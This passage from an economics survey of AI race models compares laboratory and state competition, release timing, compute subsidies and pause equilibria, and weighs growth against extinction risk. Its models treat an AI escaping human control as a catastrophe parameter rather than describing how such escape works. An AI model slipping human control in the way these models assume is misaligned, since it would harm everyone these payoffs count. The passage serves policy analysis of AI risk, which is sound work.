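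The 12-month limit matters because Gan's benchmark assumes the laboratories can wait 69 months, while their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold, without an outsider overtaking them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If coordinated laboratories can wait only a year longer, their best rule still leaves a 47 percent risk, and racing loses just over half of the value this rule would have kept. In the lower case, the limit reduces the loss from 16 to 12 percent.

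The last row of the table covers the period after the takeoff. Gan assumes that the danger then ends, for instance because a very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, racing laboratories are poorly prepared for it, because they finish the takeoff with enough safety knowledge to cut the hazard only about fivefold, compared with almost 400-fold for coordinated laboratories. If a quarter of the final state hazard persists and fades only as knowledge grows, the racers' total risk rises from 75 to nearly 96 percent. In the lower case, the loss rises from 16 to about 40 percent if the laboratories keep racing at the same speed.

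No value of $\kappa$ makes 50 percent the racing speed when the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, when a 12-month pause leaves a risk above about 49 percent, or when state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total. In a very short takeoff, each month of exposure is so dangerous that going faster starts to look safer, so beyond some speed $V$ falls as laboratories speed up. A laboratory whose rivals choose 50 percent would then do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go at full speed. With the original $\kappa$, the laboratories go at full speed when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

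The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Delay then reduces the risk so little that discounting and the externality push laboratories past the 50 percent share even without a prize.

The model simplifies the laboratories' choices in two ways. First, Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent, because customers bring no income in the model and a laboratory free to choose would move all the computing power that serves them into safety. The model therefore leaves out the main danger in the 2013 race, where teams cut safety to get ahead. Second, the laboratories keep one research share for the whole takeoff, although three quarters of the hazard in a full-speed race falls in the last three months. A common rule that let them hurry at first and slow down near the end could do better than any constant share, and the loss from racing would then be larger than 70 percent.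 But racing laboratories that could see one another's progress might also slow down near the end, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms sometimes do, and that would make the loss smaller.

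## Competition that makes firms release too early or too late

In Gan's calibrated model, competition makes laboratories go too fast. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms can release a product either too early or too late when only real use can fully reveal how safe it is. A firm may release early to get ahead of its rival, or wait so that the rival takes the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe.

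### Releasing now or testing first

Two firms each have a new AI product, and there are two periods. A firm alone in the market earns 100 per period if its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, the firm earns nothing, pays liability of 100 in the examples below, and then withdraws the product, so the harm lasts only one period. If both firms are in the market, each earns or loses half as much.

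If a firm waits, it tests its product during the first period. The test never flags a safe product and flags an unsafe one with probability $\beta$. If the rival has already released, the waiting firm also sees how the rival's product turned out. A first mover with a safe product keeps a share $k > 1/2$ of the market when the rival arrives.

If a product is less than 50 percent likely to be unsafe, both firms release it immediately, which is also best for them jointly. Choi and colleagues therefore focus on higher risks, where a firm expects to lose money in the first period. It may still release the product, either to gain a head start or because real use reveals for certain whether the product is safe.

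### Why similar products encourage haste

Suppose that testing is perfect. An early release then teaches the firms nothing that a test wouldn't, so together they do best by waiting. But a head start is valuable to each of them if both products turn out to be safe, because only then will the two compete later. If $P$ is the probability that both are safe, the head start is worth

$$g = 100\,P\left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

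Let $c$ be the loss that a firm expects in the first period if it releases alone.

- If $g$ is more than $c$, each firm releases early whatever the other does.
- If $g$ is between $c/2$ and $c$, a firm releases early only if its rival does, because the two then split the first-period loss. Both releasing and both waiting are equilibria. Choi and colleagues attribute early release here to the fear of missing out.
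- If $g$ is less than $c/2$, both firms wait.

Similarity matters because it raises $P$. Suppose each product is 55 percent likely to be unsafe, which makes $c$ equal to 10, and the first mover keeps 90 percent of the market. If the two risks are unrelated, both products are safe about 20 percent of the time and $g$ is 8, so the firms might still wait. If the products are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, $P$ is 45 percent and $g$ is 18, so both firms release early and lose 22 percent of the profit they could have had together. Choi and colleagues think real AI products are becoming more alike because developers build many of them on a few underlying models.

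### Letting the rival go first

Similarity can also cause delay, because a firm can learn more about its own product from the experience of a similar rival. This matters when tests are imperfect. The next table shows the outcome for two firms with identical risks and a 59 percent chance that both products are unsafe. The losses, calculated from the paper's formulas, are shares of the firms' best joint profit.

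| First mover's later market share | Tests catch 80% of unsafe products | Tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait, but should release: 14% lost | Both wait, as they should: 0% |
| 90% | Both release, as they should: 0% | Both release, but should wait: 23% lost |

In the top left case, each firm expects 11.5 if both release and 9.9 if both wait. But a firm that releases alone expects only 6.6, while its rival expects 16.4. Neither firm goes first, because the first pays for the whole experiment, while the second enters only if the result is good and still gets 40 percent of the market.

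In the bottom right case, where tests are better, each firm expects 14.9 if both wait. If only one waits, it expects 4.1 and the firm that releases expects 18.9. Both therefore release, and each expects 11.5.

With these payoffs and identical risks, firms can release too late but not too early if test accuracy is below $\beta = 1/\sqrt{2k}$, and too early but not too late if it is above. This threshold is 91 percent when the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market and 75 percent when it keeps 90 percent.

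Choi and colleagues also let both similarity and test accuracy vary. Firms release too early when the risk is between 50 percent and $2k/(1+2k)$, where $k$ is the share of the market that the first mover keeps. If that share is 90 percent, the upper limit is 64 percent. There is too little early release from that limit up to a risk of about 73 percent. Above that, both firms correctly wait.

These ranges assume that when there are two equilibria, the firms settle on the one that is better for both, but they may not. In the bottom right case, raising the risk from 59 to 63 percent makes mutual waiting an equilibrium, but mutual release remains one too. If each firm expects the other to release, both release and lose 56 percent of their best joint profit.

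Firms may also wait too long when their products' risks are unrelated and being first brings little advantage. The rival's product will probably fail, and the firm that waited may then have the market to itself.

### When delay is good for everyone else

So far, the only losses counted are the firms' own. An unsafe product can harm other people by more than its maker has to pay, but a safe one also benefits customers by more than its maker earns. Choi and colleagues show that the firms' joint interest matches society's when

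$$\text{liability} = \frac{\text{total harm}}{1 + \text{customers' benefit}/\text{profit}}.$$

If customers gain as much from a safe product as its maker does, the maker should be liable for half the harm an unsafe one causes. Full liability would make firms too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only half the benefit.

With that benefit and a liability of 100, society is better off if the firms in the top left case wait whenever an unsafe product would cause more than about 217 in harm. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, society is always better off if neither firm releases early. In that case, the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public but reduces the firms' profits.

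Setting liability at the right level doesn't stop firms from rushing to beat each other. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the first mover's advantage, for instance by supporting AI models that anyone can download and run, and making AI systems less alike by giving academic researchers more computing power and data. They think direct regulation is justified where these measures are too weak. Weakening the first mover's advantage can also make firms wait too long. In the table's case of moderate harms, cutting the first mover's share from 90 to 60 percent prevents premature release if tests catch 90 percent of unsafe products, but causes excessive delay if they catch 80 percent.

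### A model where waiting always improves the product

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", models two firms that learn nothing from each other's releases. A product becomes better and safer at a diminishing rate as it is developed. The first firm to release gets a share $\alpha$ of the market, and each release does harm that depends on how unfinished the product is.

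In the main example, $\alpha$ is 70 percent. If the unit of time is a year, each year of development closes 63 percent of the remaining gap in quality, and everyone discounts the future at 10 percent a year. A firm with no rival would release after 2.40 years. Qi reports that two competing firms both release after 0.38 years, while releasing after 2.64 years would be best for society. Welfare, which includes the harm to the public, is −0.587 in the race and 0.705 at the best date, so the share of value lost is 183 percent.

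But the reported outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium under the paper's own payoffs. A firm whose rival releases at 0.38 years expects a profit of 0.15 if it releases at the same time and 0.21 if it waits until 2.40 years. In equilibrium, one firm releases at 0.38 years and the other at 2.40. The first firm's larger market share offsets its poorer product, so both expect 0.21. Together they lose $2\alpha - 1$, or 40 percent, of the profit they would have made by both releasing at 2.40 years. By Qi's welfare measure, the loss to society is then about 92 percent, half what he reports.

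Of the four policies Qi compares, a minimum quality standard works best, because it can hold both firms back until the best date. They then release as soon as the standard allows, since by that time neither gains by waiting. Enforceable promises to wait until 2.40 years do almost as well, with welfare of 0.702. Qi calculates that a tax equal to the harm raises welfare only to 0.109, because it doesn't remove the advantage of releasing first. This calculation again assumes that both firms release together.

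Qi's most surprising claim is that a compulsory waiting period makes products worse. He argues that firms would declare a product finished earlier to start the waiting period sooner, and that regulators would not let them improve it while they waited. The derivation in the appendix doesn't support this. The delay lowers the value of leading and of following by the same proportion, so it cancels out. Firms would still finish the product at 0.38 years, and the public would get the same product later. Qi adds that a delay could improve quality if firms could keep working during it.

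Qi also finds that adding competitors makes the first release earlier. In his example, a third firm moves it from 0.38 to 0.17 years, assuming the first mover still gets 70 percent of the market.

### Changing the price of computing power

A public body could also try to influence how carefully firms develop their products by changing what firms pay for computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The model is a Tullock contest in which each competitor's chance of winning depends on performance instead of spending. A disaster deprives everyone of the prize and may cause them further losses.

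If a competitor spends $X_p$ on performance and $X_s$ on safety, its performance $p$ and its odds $s$ of avoiding disaster are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = \frac{A X_s^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing power, and $\theta$ measures how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe. Multiplying the computing power used for both safety and performance by $x$ multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by $x^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. So if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, growth in computing power makes systems more dangerous unless firms devote a larger share of it to safety.

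Jensen and colleagues find that competition doesn't make equal firms shift enough. Higher prices therefore make the race safer when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and more dangerous otherwise. They checked this by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but they don't prove it.

Suppose there are two equal firms, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, $A$ is 10, $B$ is 1, and a disaster costs the firms only the prize. Cutting the price of computing power from 1 to a quarter lowers the disaster risk from 38 to 32 percent when $\theta$ is 0.5, and raises it from 12 to 17 percent when $\theta$ is 2. (Only the direction of each change is meaningful, since the levels depend on the units of performance.)

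When $\theta$ is 1, the risk is 26 percent at any price. The firms also spend a quarter of their expected prize on the race itself, so they keep $0.74 \times 0.75$, or 56 percent, of the prize and lose 44 percent. Coordinated firms could keep almost all of the prize. Performance only decides who wins, so they could develop very little performance and make it very safe at almost no cost.

### Whom to subsidize

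A public body has more options if it can charge each firm a different price for computing power, but Jensen and colleagues find that modest subsidies often increase the risk of disaster. A firm can use cheap computing power to improve performance as easily as safety, and its rival may neglect safety to keep up. A very large subsidy to one firm avoids both problems because its rivals can barely compete. The firm can then concentrate on safety, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. This result assumes that better performance has no value beyond winning.

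In one example, one firm is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price. Subsidizing the more productive firm is best when safety is moderately hard to maintain as performance improves, because a bigger lead eases the pressure on that firm. If safety is very hard to maintain, subsidizing neither firm is best.

Subsidizing the more cautious firm isn't reliably safer either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy helps when the cautious firm thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, but it can do harm when their views are closer. If the firms differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less cautious one. That firm then has less need to skimp on safety to win, and the cautious firm won't skimp much to catch up.

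Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for firms that commit to a level of safety in future work. They also report that Han and colleagues, in a 2021 paper, compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but unlike the subsidies, the taxes could also suppress too much innovation.

In a paper on frontier compute, Gan asks where a single regulated laboratory with no rivals should get the computing power for extra safety research. Taking it from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, but customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during that period. Taking it from capability research would delay the finished system instead. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they would get more than about 63.5 percent of the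 computing power after the takeoff. Below that share, some should come from capability research as well.

### Why these losses are usually smaller than extinction

A firm in the model of Choi and colleagues can lose over half its potential profit, and society can lose nearly everything it could have gained from the products in Qi's model. Both losses are shares of what one product is worth. Unlike extinction, the harm from a bad release, the use people forgo during a delay and the effort wasted on competing all leave the rest of the economy and later generations in place.

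Treating harm as recoverable also affects which choice looks best. In the bottom right case of the earlier table, an unsafe product reaches the market 59 percent of the time if both firms release early, and 11 percent of the time if they test first. Releasing early loses the firms 23 percent of their profit. If an unsafe release instead destroyed all future value, and that value were far larger than the profits, releasing early would lose 54 percent of it in expectation.

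In the top left case, the judgment reverses. Waiting costs the firms 14 percent of their profit but lowers the chance of an unsafe release from 59 to 21 percent. If an unsafe release meant extinction, the delay would be a large gain.

A firm can wait and learn from a rival's mistake only if it survives that mistake. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, staying out does not protect a firm from the consequences.

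## Models in which states prefer to stop

Two governments may each prefer that both stop building an AI that could escape human control, yet keep racing because each expects the other to continue. Several models of this situation have two stable outcomes, a race and a mutual pause, so the same payoffs can lead to no loss of future value or a very large loss.

### The choice to race or pause

Roussel and colleagues model two states that want artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. A state that races has a safety level $s$ of 0.85, so if it wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses develops slowly with full precautions. Its safety level is 1, and it can still win.

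Four quantities shape the choice:

- The capability gap $\Delta$ is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage $W$ runs from 0 to 1, and a state gets $1-W$ if its rival wins safely. It plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, $C$, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and $C$ can be larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty $\sigma$ determines how much luck matters. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but in their formula one state always gets it. It works as the inverse of decisiveness, so a $\sigma$ of 0.1 matches an $m$ of 10 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

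A state that wins with probability $P$ expects

$$P\,[s - (1-s)C] + (1-P)\,[s'(1-W) - (1-s')C],$$

where $s'$ is its rival's safety level. Take equal states, a $W$ of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.1. Each wins half the time if both make the same choice, and a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
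| **Pause** | $0.500$ | $0.182 - 0.123C$ |
| **Race** | $0.695 - 0.123C$ | $0.425 - 0.150C$ |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's expected gains from 0.500 to 0.695 but creates a 12.3 percent risk of catastrophe. The state is better off racing only if $C$ is below about 1.6. If the rival races, joining in raises the state's expected gains from 0.182 to 0.425 and the risk only from 12.3 to 15 percent, because the rival's racing already creates most of the risk. The state is then better off racing if $C$ is below about 8.9.

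The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when $C$ is below 1.6 and a coordination game with two equilibria when $C$ is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

| $C$ | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | Equilibrium | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 | 0.06 or 0.28 | Both race | 45% |
| 5 | 0.50 or 0.08 | −0.43 or −0.33 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 165% |
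| 10 | 0.50 or −0.53 | −1.04 or −1.08 | Both pause | 0% |

Joint racing causes a loss of $L = 0.15 + 0.3C$. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss ranges from 15 to 63 percent and exceeds 50 percent only when $C$ is above about 1.2.

Shares above 100 percent depend on where the scale's zero is set. Roussel and colleagues score a rival's safe victory at zero when $W$ is 1. Catastrophe could be scored at zero instead, which makes sense if it destroys everything the states already have. Joint racing then loses 15 percent of the value at any $C$. Moving the zero doesn't change any state's decision, but it does change what "most of the value" means. The figures below use the original scale.

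### Leads, luck and a smaller prize

A modest lead has two opposite effects. Suppose the frontrunner would win 73 percent of the time if both states made the same choice (a $\Delta$ of 0.1). The laggard then has more to gain from racing against a state that pauses, so a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium only once $C$ reaches 2.8. But the frontrunner has less to fear from pausing alone. Above a $C$ of 4.3, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too, so the race is no longer an equilibrium.

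A frontrunner with a large lead may pause while the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this *subversion*. If the frontrunner would win 95 percent of the time, it always pauses, and the laggard races when $C$ is below 3.9 because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. The loss is 14 percent when $C$ is 2 and never exceeds 24 percent, because the laggard usually fails.

Anything that makes victory less valuable or less certain favours a pause. For equal states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling $\sigma$ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

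### If states can slow down by degrees

Roussel and colleagues allow only a full pause or a full race, because they think governments decide in such broad terms. The coordination problem depends on this restriction. If two equal states could choose any safety level between 85 and 100 percent, the main example would have exactly one equilibrium at each $C$. Both states would race at full speed when $C$ was below 3.25, take full precautions when it was above 4, and take partial precautions in between.

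Small steps change the result because a small change in safety can raise a state's payoff when a large one would lower it. At a $C$ of 2, racing outright against a state that pauses lowers a state's payoff from 0.50 to 0.45, but cutting safety by only 5 points raises it to 0.53, so a pause that looks stable would break down. At a $C$ of 5, a race would break down for the same reason. Pausing alone lowers a state's payoff from −0.33 to −0.43, but adding 5 points of safety raises it slightly, and the state's rival then has reason to do the same.

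This weakens the case for a pause when states are moderately worried and strengthens it when they are very worried. An agreement between moderately worried states would also need a way to detect small breaches, since those are the ones that benefit the state that commits them.

### RAND's models of the United States and China

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability $x < 1/2$. If either country accelerates, both have an expected loss of $c$.

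Accelerating alone raises a country's expected gains by $(\tfrac{1}{2} - x)(A - B)$. If that is more than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, joint restraint and joint acceleration are both equilibria. A danger worth less than half the first-mover advantage $A - B$ can therefore be enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium, although the report's summary of its main result suggests that the danger must outweigh the whole advantage.

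Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 20 percent. The dividing line is then $c = 24$. Each country gets 60 if both restrain themselves and $60 - c$ if both accelerate, so the prisoner's dilemma, where $c$ is at most 24, can destroy at most 40 percent of the value. At $c = 45$, the loss is either zero, if both restrain themselves, or 75 percent, if both accelerate.

Pausing is never the best response to a country that accelerates, however large $c$ is, because one accelerating country creates the entire danger and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the moratorium model, by contrast, holding back alone reduces risk by 2.7 points, and this small reduction eventually makes a lone pause worthwhile.

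They also study a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose both countries use a grim trigger, so that a single acceleration ends restraint for good. If the two paces earn the same income before AGI arrives, their formula implies that restraint lasts whenever

$$c > a\,(\tfrac{1}{2} - x)(A - B),$$

where $a$ is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. At 10 percent a round, the dividing line in the example falls from 24 to 2.4. A country that breaks the agreement gains a head start for one round but lives with the danger for the rest of the race. The threat works only if its rival notices, so Abraham and colleagues put verification at the centre of their advice. As AGI gets closer and $a$ rises, the threat weakens. It also weakens if acceleration earns more along the way.

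In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his basic game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for the United States and China to sabotage each other. Repetition, "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of a preemptive strike all strengthen the incentives to compete. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible once he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. In both RAND models, shared danger makes restraint worthwhile.

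Sabotage is a loss in Root's basic game, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to disable its projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons.

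Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, looks for a way to sustain cooperation without such a threat of attack. In this scheme, developers share safety knowledge, which becomes more valuable as more of them join, while audits and exclusion from the shared pool deter cheating. The formal support is thin, because Young assumes that audits miss a fifth of violations but bases the proof sketch on a theorem that requires perfect monitoring.

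### Is the race a stag hunt?

Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a *stag hunt*. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) treat the United States and China as the hunters, and the stag represents both avoiding dangerous mistakes and gaining from trade. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view from the assumptions of people who favour racing. They argue that if ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it risks great-power war as well as loss of control, so states that put survival first should prefer joint restraint.

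*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the argument to one line of algebra. If neither side builds ASI, nothing changes. A side that builds alone gains $G$ if the system stays under control and loses $D$ if it doesn't, which happens with probability $q$. Building alone is then worse than a joint pause when

$$q > \frac{G}{G + D}.$$

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the risk of doom must exceed 50 percent for a state to prefer stopping. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post makes this point in response to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a state can't retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence.

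This test is stricter than the moratorium model's. At a 15 percent risk, doom must be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with a $C$ of 1.6 in the moratorium model. In the post, nobody gets ASI under a pause, and a lone builder always wins, so racing alone is more tempting.

A commenter on the post objects that $G$ may be enormous for a leader who expects ASI to save him from ageing and death. The post also quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection that a state months behind could be behind for good, so any agreement would be unstable. The post replies that the threshold for $q$ does not depend on how bad losing would be. That is correct, but the harm from losing does affect how much trust a pause requires.

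Suppose building carries a 10 percent risk of doom, and doom is 20 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below 55 percent. If losing is ten times as bad, that chance must be below 18 percent. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but in the second, a moderate suspicion is enough to start a race. If the risk were at the threshold where the game becomes a stag hunt, a state would pause only if it were certain that its rival would too.

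### What each side expects of the other

The same calculation for two equal states in the moratorium model shows how expectations decide the loss.

| $C$ | Pause unless the rival is more likely to race than | $L$ if both pause | $L$ if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 0% | 75% |
| 3 | 52% | 0% | 105% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 165% |
| 8 | 97% | 0% | 255% |

When $C = 2$, two governments that each think there is a 30 percent chance that the other will race will both race, confirming each other's fears. If each put the chance at 10 percent, both would pause, even though their interests are the same in both cases.

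Verification is therefore more useful here than in a prisoner's dilemma. When $C$ is 1, a state does better by racing even if it has proof that its rival has paused, but when $C$ is 2, that proof is enough to make it pause. In the second case, a government could even pause first, where its rival can see it, since the rival's best reply is to pause too. This assumes that the rival can check before it commits itself, and that the first state can't resume in secret.

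Changing the payoffs still matters near the boundaries. Raising $C$ from 1 to 2 makes a pause possible, and raising it from 2 to 5 means each side needs to be only 20 percent confident, rather than 79 percent, that the other will hold back. But between states that are only moderately worried, lack of trust is a bigger obstacle to a pause than the payoffs are.

### How worried governments have to be

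Every argument for a voluntary pause in these models depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent risk estimate on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. They note that median forecasts for extinction alone are closer to 5 percent. The next table keeps the speed advantage from racing fixed and changes only the risk that both governments assign to racing.

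| Believed risk if both race | $C$ at which a joint pause becomes stable | $C$ at which pausing is always best |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent will not even match a rival's pause unless it considers catastrophe at least about seven times as bad as victory is good. That ratio is plausible for extinction but less so for a partial loss of control. At a risk of 1 percent, a government would stop only if it gave extinction overwhelming weight.

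The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment of the risk, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work, but the outcome can be worked out from their payoffs. Suppose one state puts $C$ at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried one knows this and races too, because pausing alone would be worse for it. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore changes nothing until that government puts $C$ above 8.9. It would then pause alone, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 15 to about 12 percent.

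Each government must also know that the other is worried. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, act65 argues that the prisoner's dilemma lasts only while both players believe they can race and win. Evidence that racers lose control of what they build would end the dilemma, but only if both sides saw and accepted it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. They cite public letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the international summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls come mainly from the United States. None of it gives a value for $C$. The White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, which is evidence against a rising perception of danger.

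*The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the moratorium model, treats whether the conditions for a pause currently hold as a separate question. The evidence about China is especially hard to interpret. The LessWrong post mentions that Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but admits that an outsider can't tell how much weight to give the remark.

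## How the loss changes with whose interests are counted

Most race models add up only the racers' payoffs. Gan points out that his coordinated benchmark isn't a social optimum, because it leaves out customers' gains and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the laboratories.

### Customers and other people alive today

Counting customers changes the share of value lost, $L$, very little if their gains rise and fall with the laboratories' profits. If customers always gain twice as much as the laboratories, counting them triples the total value under both racing and coordination, so $L$ stays the same. Timing can still matter to customers. In Gan's main case, the common rule leaves them about 95 percent of the computing power during the takeoff, compared with 45 percent in a race, but they wait longer for better models. The model has no prices or demand, so it can't show which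 outcome customers would prefer.

People outside the laboratories also stand to lose what they had before the race began. Let $Z$ be the value of everything people already have and $G$ the value that AI would add. If a disaster with probability $P$ destroys both, people expect $(1-P)(Z+G)$ with AI and $Z$ without it. Ignoring delay, AI is worth the risk when

$$\frac{G}{Z} > \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

At Gan's 75 percent racing risk, AI would have to add three times the value of everything people already have to be worth the risk. At the 25 percent risk in his lower case, it would have to add a third of the value of what people already have. Under the common rule, where the risks are 5.8 and 3.8 percent, gains of about 6 and 4 percent are enough. This threshold doesn't apply to a laboratory that counts only its future business, since even a 25 percent chance of a large business is better than none.

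The share lost by racing instead of coordinating, $L$, changes much less. Delay postpones $G$ but not $Z$, so the more people value what they already have, the less the delay matters. $L$ rises from 70 percent toward 73 percent in the main case and from 16 percent toward 22 percent in the lower case.

### How much risk growth is worth

Whether AI could add enough value to justify a given risk depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) models a planner who weighs faster growth against extinction. In its simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent ($g$) and carries a 1 percent risk ($\delta$) of killing everyone.

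Let $v(c)$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, when consumption is $c$. One more year of AI brings growth worth $g$ and a risk that costs $\delta v(c)$. The planner therefore stops when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Jones puts $v$ at about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth around \$250,000 and a person consumes about \$40,000 a year. With $g/\delta$ at 10, the planner uses AI until $v$ reaches 10. How long that takes depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the planner runs AI for 40 years, making people 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with people 57 percent richer and a 4 percent risk of extinction. Doubling the annual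 danger to 2 percent lowers $g/\delta$ to 5, and the planner never starts because $v$ is already above that.

These results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when $\gamma$ is above 1. On Jones's scale, where death is zero and life today is 6, unlimited wealth at a $\gamma$ of 2 raises wellbeing only to 7. That is a gain of one sixth, but justifying a 75 percent risk would require a gain of three times today's wellbeing.

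Jones then considers a one-time gamble. The planner accepts AI if its extinction risk is below

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U(\text{no AI})}{U(\text{AI})},$$

where $U$ is total discounted wellbeing if people survive. The table gives this cutoff for an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately. In two of the columns, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent.

| $\gamma$ | Richer only | Richer, deaths halved | Richer only, less discounting | Richer, deaths halved, less discounting |
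|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7% | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 1% | 91% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 and AI only makes people richer, the 5.8 percent risk under Gan's common rule is worth taking, but neither of the racing risks is. If AI also halves the death rate, the 25 percent racing risk is worth taking too. Longer lives justify more risk because their value doesn't shrink as people grow richer.

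The last column shows that caring more about the future doesn't always mean accepting less risk. If each generation lives twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time. Jones notes that a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for that doubling alone. But his planner can only adopt AI now or never, so a cutoff of 91 percent doesn't justify a race if waiting a few years would bring the same benefits at a lower risk.

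*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, puts two competing teams into Jones's simple model. The loser gets 30 percent less consumption than the winner, and the follower needs 1.8 more years of AI use than the leader to overtake it. At a $\gamma$ of 1, Currie calculates that the leader must use AI for 139 years' worth of growth to deter the follower, while the planner would use it for 40. Expected wellbeing is 4.9 in the race, 6.7 under the planner and 6 without AI, so $L$ is 27 percent.

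That calculation leaves out the extra growth the follower would get from the AI use it needs to overtake the leader. Under the thesis's own payoffs, including that growth raises the leader's AI use to about 239 years' worth, lowers the chance of survival to 9 percent and raises $L$ to 59 percent. With a $\gamma$ of 2, people gain little from extra wealth and have less reason to race for it, so the same race stops after about 16 years' worth, at a 15 percent risk, and $L$ is 5 percent.

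### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much of its income a society should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at roughly \$10 million, so a 1 percent risk of death is equivalent to a loss of about \$100,000 per person, or \$34 trillion for 340 million Americans. A laboratory's own payoff includes almost none of this loss.

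If $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, the best share satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \cdot \delta \cdot \tilde V.$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, $\delta$ is the remaining risk, and $\tilde V$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of $\eta = 0.01$, $\delta = 1$ percent and $\tilde V = 180$, the right side is 1.8 percent.

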